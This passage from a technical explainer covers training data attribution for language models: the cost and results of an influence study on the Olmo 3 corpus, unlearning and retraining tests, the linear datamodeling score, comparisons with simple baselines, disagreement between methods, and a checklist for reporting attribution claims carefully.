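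The pipeline took the equivalent of about 37,000 hours on one Nvidia H200, a high-end graphics processor. Computing the documents' gradients took 20,000 of those hours, sorting the corpus into topics and formats took 8,000, and the unlearning experiments took 6,000. Computing the benchmarks' gradients took only 20 hours, so another benchmark adds little computing time. At the same rate per token, computing gradients for all 1.1 billion sorted documents would take about 4 million hours. That is nearly three times the processor time Ai2 needed to train its largest Olmo 3 model, which explains why Matlin and colleagues used a sample.

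They also decided not to release the document scores, partly because such scores could help people find private or memorised text in the corpus. The paper does list eight documents by identifier, without their text. Withholding the scores is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a group's average depends on a handful of documents. Matlin and colleagues' project page lists the group scores as pending.

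### What the unlearning test compared

In their main unlearning test, Matlin and colleagues used the 24 topics rather than the 576 groups. For each topic and benchmark, they compared unlearning the 200 top-scored documents with unlearning 200 random ones from the same topic. They ran each comparison with three random seeds, which gave 72 pairs per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Median extra loss of accuracy from unlearning the top-scored documents | 95% interval |
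|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 points | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 points | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 points | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 points | −0.43 to −0.09 |

For SocialIQA, the top-scored documents clearly did more damage than random ones. The result is weak for MMLU STEM, where it passed one statistical test and failed another, and there is no reliable difference for MMLU Social Sciences. For ARC-Challenge, random documents did slightly more damage than the top-scored ones.

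Both sets of documents came from the same topic, so the test shows whether the scores can pick out important documents within a topic, but not whether high-scoring topics matter more than low-scoring ones, which is what a map of the corpus is supposed to show. The strongest evidence in the study therefore supports the document scores, which its authors considered too noisy to use alone.

Other experiments in the paper compare topics directly, and their results support the map less well. When the model unlearned documents from one topic at a time, unlearning education and jobs did the most damage on average across the four benchmarks, although literature had the highest average score for SocialIQA. Unlearning random documents from the whole corpus did about as much damage as unlearning documents from many single topics. Industrial documentation was the top-scoring group for MMLU STEM and MMLU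 Social Sciences, yet unlearning documents on industrial topics did little harm to either.

Matlin and colleagues also tested three tasks that involve understanding hints, social blunders and people's hidden motives. Unlearning pages about social life lowered accuracy on these tasks by 12 to 24 points more than a control did, depending on how they scored the answers. Unlearning scientific pages had no clear effect. The influence scores did not predict these results. Social life had only a middling score, and across the 24 topics the scores had almost no correlation with the drop in accuracy.

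Because unlearning has side effects of its own, a developer who wants to cut or expand a topic in the training data still needs to retrain a small model on the changed data mix.

### Mean or total

Matlin and colleagues ranked groups by their mean score. Ranking by total can give the opposite order. If group A has a million documents with an average score of 0.001, and group B has a thousand with an average of 0.1, B ranks higher by mean, but A ranks higher by total, with 1,000 to B's 100.

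The mean is better for deciding which kind of text to collect more of, because it estimates what a typical extra document would add. The total is better for deciding whether the model could do without a group. Identifying where an ability mostly comes from also requires the total, because a tiny group can have a very high mean and still contribute little.

Academic writing on science and technology has about 1,300 times as many documents as customer support about literature, so its total score could match that group's even if its mean were less than a thousandth as large. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the groups by their number of tokens, the book-club pages no longer came first for SocialIQA, and the largest contributions came from bigger groups of technical text and tutorials.

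TrackStar scales every gradient to the same length, so the sum of a group's scores no longer estimates the effect of removing the group. The average score shows how closely the group's documents align with a benchmark, and multiplying it by the group's size gives only a rough idea of the total contribution.

The size of a group of documents doesn't reliably predict its influence, so the influence has to be measured. Koh and colleagues found that in a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid crowdworkers, the number of examples a worker had written didn't predict that worker's influence on the model. In another dataset, which was labelled by automatic rules, the rules that labelled more examples had more influence, but the more accurate rules did not. Paying contributors by volume would have roughly matched their influence in the second dataset but not in the first.

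Positive and negative document scores can also offset each other in both the mean and the total. The next table adds a group C, in which 500 documents score +0.1 and 500 score −0.1, and shows how individual scores could produce A's total.

| Group | Documents | Sum of positive scores | Sum of negative scores | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 1,800 | −800 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
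| B | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.1 |
| C | 1,000 | 50 | −50 | 0 | 0 |

If the scores are right, removing only the harmful half of C would help the model by 50, even though C as a whole looks irrelevant. The harmful documents in A hurt the model eight times as much as everything in B helps it. An analyst who reports group scores should therefore give the positive and negative sums separately, along with the number of documents. The separate sums aren't available with one gradient per group, because the positive and negative contributions cancel before the score is computed.

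### Choosing the groups

Groups, like levels, should match the decisions that someone can make, even if another grouping would fit the model better. Gradient clusters separate helpful from harmful documents better, but they have no names, so someone has to read samples from each cluster to find out what it contains. A developer also can't easily write a rule to collect more documents like the ones in a cluster.

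Topic and format labels are easier to understand, but the classifiers that assign them make mistakes. On pages where the larger model that supplied the reference labels was fairly confident, WebOrganizer's topic classifier is right 93.5% of the time and its format classifier 91.8%. If the errors are independent, about one page in seven has at least one wrong label. This matters little for a group with millions of pages. But the smallest group, technical documentation about social life, has only 436 of the 1.1 billion pages, and half of those could be there by mistake if the classifiers wrongly put one page in five million into the group. Anyone who finds a very high score in a very small group should read some of its pages before using the group's labels to describe the result.

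A group also must be large enough to have a stable average. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of documents, so an average over 10,000 documents is about five times as precise as one over 436. Small groups are safer for finding rare items such as wrong labels or planted text, and the QNLI results suggest starting with at most about 16 examples. If a larger group looks suspicious, the analyst can split it and score the parts.

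Copies of the same text should go in the same group, because splitting them across groups can make each group look less important than it is. With the copies together, a retraining test can measure their full effect, although this doesn't correct the underestimate in the example with eleven documents.

Fixing the groups before looking at the scores is also important. An analyst who looks for something in common among the 1,000 highest-scoring documents will nearly always find something. Matlin and colleagues avoided this problem by using categories that other researchers had already defined. A second grouping is a further safeguard and takes little work once the document scores exist. For instance, if literature scores highly when documents are grouped by topic, the analyst can check whether it still does when each format counts in proportion to its size, or when one unusual format is left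 out.

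## Checking an attribution before relying on it

Attribution scores are estimates, however carefully an analyst chooses the groups, so anyone who plans to delete, pay for or publicly blame a piece of training data should test the scores first. This table lists the tests roughly from strongest to weakest, and the stronger ones generally take more resources.

| Test | What it checks | Level of the claim | Models to train |
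|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the named data | Whether the model changes when that data is missing | Whatever the tester removed: document, group or source | At least two, and thousands for an ordinary page |
| Predicting many retrainings on random subsets | Whether a method's scores predict the effect of large random removals | Random groups | Usually 100 or more |
| Unlearning with matched controls | Whether losing these documents does more damage than losing similar ones | Group, or a chosen set of documents | None from scratch, but a short run for each set and each control |
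| Planted documents | Whether a method can find a source that the tester already knows | Document, or the set that states one fact | One, usually by fine-tuning |
| Human inspection | Whether the text supports the answer | Document or chunk | None |

### Retraining without the named data

Only retraining without the attributed data measures the leave-one-out effect directly. This test needs a control, because a model trained on less data may get worse no matter which data is removed. A good control is a model trained with the same amount of randomly chosen text removed instead.

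An ordinary page has too small an effect for this test, so researchers usually remove all of a query's top-ranked documents together. Yu and colleagues did this for a set of facts and retrained the model with eight random seeds. With the largest removals, accuracy fell by 8% when standard TRAK chose the documents, and by 40% when the documents were chosen by a version of TRAK using Yu and colleagues' gradients, which give more weight to confidently predicted tokens. This is strong evidence that the new version finds sets of documents that matter. The top-ranked document in each set might still be irrelevant, since the others could account for the whole drop.

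### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* introduced, tests a method on many removals at once. It has four steps:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training documents, S₁ to S_M, each typically half of the whole.
2. Train a model on each subset S and record f(S), such as the probability that it gives to the answer.
3. Predict each result by adding up the attribution scores of the documents in the subset.
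4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the results, and average it over many queries.

In symbols, τᵢ is the score of document i and d is the difference between a subset's predicted rank and its actual rank. If there are no ties:

g(S) = sum of τᵢ over all documents i in S

LDS = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (M(M² − 1))

Suppose a corpus has four documents, and a method scores A at 5, B at 6, C at 3 and D at 1. There are six ways to keep half of the documents.

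| Documents kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Probability after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 11 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 |
| A, C | 8 | 3 | 0.39 | 2 |
| B, C | 9 | 2 | 0.38 | 3 |
| A, D | 6 | 5 | 0.37 | 4 |
| B, D | 7 | 4 | 0.36 | 5 |
| C, D | 4 | 6 | 0.34 | 6 |

Four of the ranks are wrong by one place, so the LDS is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89, which would be an excellent score for a real method. But the method ranks B as the most important document, while the retrained models show that it is A. In those models, replacing A with B lowers the probability whether the other document is C or D.

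A single page is even easier to miss in a real corpus. If a page accounts for 1% of the variation between random halves, a method that scored it zero and got everything else right would still have a correlation of about 0.995.

*ExPLAIND* (2025) shows that the best method depends on how much training data is removed. Its tests on a small image classifier used subsets ranging from half of the training data to all but one example. TRAK had the highest LDS at every size except when only one example was removed, where the paper's own method scored higher. The *TRAK* paper reports that scores on subsets with half and three-quarters of the data agreed closely, so the exact size seems to matter little when the removals are large.

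A good LDS doesn't support a claim about a source either. A random half of a corpus contains about half of Wikipedia and half of arXiv, so it can't show what happens when a model is trained without any Wikipedia. To test scores for sources or topics, an analyst should sample whole sources or topics at random.

Adding up scores also fails when documents depend on each other. Suppose documents A and B each state the first half of a fact, and C and D each state the second half. A model trained on two of the four can answer only if it has both halves, which is true of four of the six combinations. All four documents are equally important, so fair scores give every combination the same total and cannot predict which ones work. *GRASP* (2026) calls this kind of sum brittle for corpora with duplicates and clusters of related text. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026)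 instead predicts the result for each combination directly. On a task with twelve training groups, its predictions correlated with the real results at 0.164, compared with 0.031 for sums of scores. Both correlations are weak, so ignoring interactions explains only part of the prediction error.

Chance differences between training runs lower even a perfect method's LDS. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compares the variance from chance with the variance from the choice of subset. If the ratio of the first to the second is λ and the tester averages R runs per subset, the correlation is divided by √(1 + λ/R).

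| Model | Typical λ | Highest possible correlation, one run per subset | Highest possible correlation, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier of small photographs | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A low score may therefore mean that the tester trained too few models. Vary and colleagues show how to estimate λ from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. Their correction reproduced the usual five-run score with one-half to one-fifth as many retrainings.

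Scores from different papers are hard to compare. EK-FAC scored 0.26 on GPT-2 in Quirke and colleagues' comparison, but 0.464 in Vary and colleagues' test, which averaged attribution scores from ten models.

Even with the correction, nobody is likely to run this test on a large pretrained model. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets. Five training runs on each of 100 subsets would cost about $690 million if each run cost half as much as training the largest Olmo 3 model.

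### Unlearning with matched controls

This test compares the damage from unlearning the named documents with the damage from unlearning a control set. Controls from the same topic, as in the Olmo 3 unlearning test, can't show that the topic itself matters, so testing for that requires controls from other topics.

The two sets should also match in other ways. Banaei and colleagues matched their pairs of documents by source, length and how well the model already predicted them. A tester could choose a control for each named document in the same way, as long as both documents were in the training data.

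The tester also has to check that the model lost the content. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) notes that no standard measure of true unlearning exists. Its reference point is a retrained model, but most people use unlearning to avoid retraining.

### Planted documents

If a tester invents facts and trains a model on them, as with FakeWiki, the tester knows the correct attribution in advance. This tests the attribution method, but a method that passes may still be wrong about a given model's answer.

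The result depends heavily on how hard the test is. When Yu and colleagues added decoys that copied the wording of their questions but described a different invented function, TRAK found almost none of the right documents. A planted test without decoys and repeated facts probably overstates how well a method would do on web pages.

Banaei and colleagues also followed their inserted documents through the rest of the training stage and found that the effect faded to 39% of its peak after another 4,000 to 6,000 training steps, and to 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. A tester who plants documents at the end of training therefore sees their effect at its strongest, and the tail-patch score has the same weakness.

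### Human inspection

Reading the named page takes minutes, and readers should do at least this for every attribution. They can see whether the fact is on the page, whether the page is a copy of something else, and whether it is about a different person with the same name. That is enough to reject a claim that the page supports the answer. It isn't enough to settle whether the page caused the answer, because influential pages often look irrelevant, and those that look relevant often had little effect.

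Readers are also good at finding connections in hindsight. A simple precaution is to mix the top-ranked pages with random pages on the same topic and hide which is which. If readers can't pick out the top-ranked ones, their explanations of why those pages matter are weak evidence.

### Attribution methods against simple baselines

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods on choosing training data, finding unsafe examples and tracing facts. They also tested simpler tools that don't estimate influence. The last four rows of this table are for attribution on Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters.

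| Task | Measure | Best simple tool | Best attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing web text for pretraining | Average test score (49.8 with random text) | 50.6, a classifier of educational value | 50.3, gradient similarity |
| Choosing fine-tuning examples | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (60.2 with random examples) | 62.4, similarity of internal states | 60.0, LESS |
| Finding unsafe examples | Quality of ranking, where 1 is perfect | 0.83, Wildguard | 0.70, LESS |
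| The same, with refusals of unsafe requests mixed in | Quality of ranking | 0.82, Wildguard | 0.52, LESS |
| Tracing altered facts | Share of supporting examples in the top 50 | 0.38, similarity of internal states | 0.50, LESS |
| Tracing facts in an older test set | Share of supporting examples in the top 50 | 0.78, keyword search | 0.23, gradient similarity |

LESS compares gradients after adjusting for their typical size. Wildguard is a language model trained to recognise unsafe text. LESS did not reliably separate the refusals from unsafe examples because the two are similar in topic and style, even though the assistant declines to help in the refusals.

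The simple tools did best everywhere except on altered facts. In fine-tuning, the two gradient methods did slightly worse than random choice on all three tests and used about eleven times as much computation. Someone who only wants better training data or a cleaner dataset therefore has good reason to try a classifier first.

In their test on altered facts, Jiao and colleagues replaced some right answers with wrong ones, such as Canada instead of Italy, because they thought the older test rewarded shared wording. They seem to be right, but attribution did not always come out ahead. With an 8-billion-parameter model, gradient similarity found 0.626 of the supporting examples and similarity of internal states found 0.625.

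Those two methods gave very different results in a removal test. Jiao and colleagues removed the ten top-ranked examples for each pair of swapped answers, such as Canada for Italy, though one pair could cover many separate facts. They then retrained the model and asked it questions to which the original model had always given the altered answer. The retrained model still gave that answer 1% of the time after removals by gradient similarity, and 20% of the time after removals by internal states. In the older test set, LESS put only 3.6% of the supporting examples in its top 50 for this model, compared with 87% for keyword search, yet removing LESS's top ten examples did more to make the model forget the facts than removing keyword search's top ten.

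These removal figures need some caution because the comparison has no random removals, and a fresh training run on all the data would probably also have dropped some of the altered answers. But the figures fit Chang and colleagues' finding that pages that state a fact are often not the ones that affect the model most.

An attribution method that works with prepared queries can fail on a model's own outputs. In their benchmark's search for unsafe examples, Jiao and colleagues used prepared unsafe answers as queries. When they used Pythia-1B's own unsafe answers instead, LESS's score fell from 0.72 to 0.006 on one dataset and from 1.00 to 0.002 on another, no better than a random order.

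### When methods disagree

Someone who can't retrain the model might run a second method and check whether it gives the same document. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, measured how often methods agree in this way. They tested twelve methods from four families, which compare gradients, the model's internal states, vectors from separate embedding models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets, then used each method to score 1,000 random training documents for each of the 35 fine-tuned models.

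They measured agreement in three ways:

- Centered kernel alignment, from 0 to 1, shows whether two methods treat the same documents as similar to each other.
- Rank correlations compare the full rankings for a query. A related measure, rank-biased overlap, gives more weight to the top.
- Pairwise predictability is the share of document pairs for which one method's scores predict which document the other method ranks higher. Guessing would give 0.5.

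Pairwise predictability was consistently above 0.75 only within a family of methods. Between families, only pairings of shared-word methods with embedding methods exceeded 0.65. The rank correlation between gradient methods and embedding methods was negligible. These patterns changed little across models.

Even within the gradient family, rankings often failed to match. Methods with and without a curvature correction had high pairwise predictability but negligible rank correlation, which suggests that, for many queries, one method put the documents in nearly the opposite order to the other. The pairwise test counts a reversed ranking as predictable because it learns the direction of the relationship separately for each query. This explanation is more likely than Schoenegger and Roth's interpretation, which is that the methods agree on the relative importance of documents but not on the full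 ranking. If two methods put 75% of pairs in the same order, one of the rank correlations, Kendall's, has to be 0.5, which is not negligible.

Even real agreement on 75% of pairs is imprecise for someone who wants to name a page, because a page that ranks above 75% of the others in a set of 1,000 documents is about 250th.

Gradient methods estimate which training documents caused an output, while embedding methods measure which documents resemble it. The two can disagree without either being faulty, but one can't substitute for the other. Agreement between methods of the same family is weak evidence, because related methods can share the same errors. Agreement between a gradient method and a keyword search on the same page is more informative, but it doesn't test whether removing that page from the training data would change the output.

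Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and publish the one that suits their claim. The best protection is to choose the method before seeing any results and report every method tried.

### A checklist for published attributions

1. What does it name: a source, a group, a document or a chunk? Check whether the method scored that unit directly or added up the scores of smaller ones.
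2. Does it claim cause or resemblance? Words such as "traces" and "comes from" can mean either. A reliable record of where a document came from doesn't settle this, because, as *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) points out, it doesn't reveal how the model would behave without that document.
3. What was the comparison? A top-ranked page means little until the reader knows how a random page on the same topic would have done, or the first result of a keyword search.
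4. How stable is the ranking? Repeating a method's own random steps on the same model should leave the page near the top. Repeating the training is a harder test, and necessary for any claim about future models. *f-INE* measures this by dividing the spread of a document's scores over three runs by their average. Its own scores varied 64% less than those of LESS by this measure.
5. What share of the corpus did the method search? If it scored a random 0.5% of the documents, there is only a 0.5% chance that the most influential one was among them. Fine-tuning data counts as part of the search too.
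6. Was the query the model's own output, or an answer that a researcher wrote?

An attribution that leaves out the second or third answer isn't ready for anyone to act on.

### Wording the result

A careful statement gives the unit, the test, the comparison and the amount of data searched. The numbers in these examples are invented.

| What the analyst did | Wording that the test supports | Wording that claims too much |
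|---|---|---|
| Searched for exact words | "This sentence occurs word for word in 14 documents in the pretraining corpus." | "The model copied this page." |
| Compared meanings | "Of 11 billion passages searched, these three were closest in meaning to the answer." | "The answer came from these passages." |
| Calculated influence scores | "Of 5 million documents scored, EK-FAC estimated that this one raised the answer's probability most. We did not retrain the model." | "This page taught the model the fact." |
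| Unlearned 200 documents and 200 controls | "Unlearning these documents lowered accuracy by 2 points more than unlearning random documents on the same topic." | "The model gets this ability from these documents." |
| Retrained without 50 pages | "Without these 50 pages, the answer's average probability fell from 0.30 to 0.12 over five runs. Removing 50 random pages left it at 0.30." | "The first page on the list is responsible." |

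Negative results need the same care. A report should say "we found no page that states this among the 5 million we searched" rather than just "we found no page that states this". It should also give the margin of error for a small effect, so that readers can tell whether the page doesn't matter or the test was too small to detect its effect.
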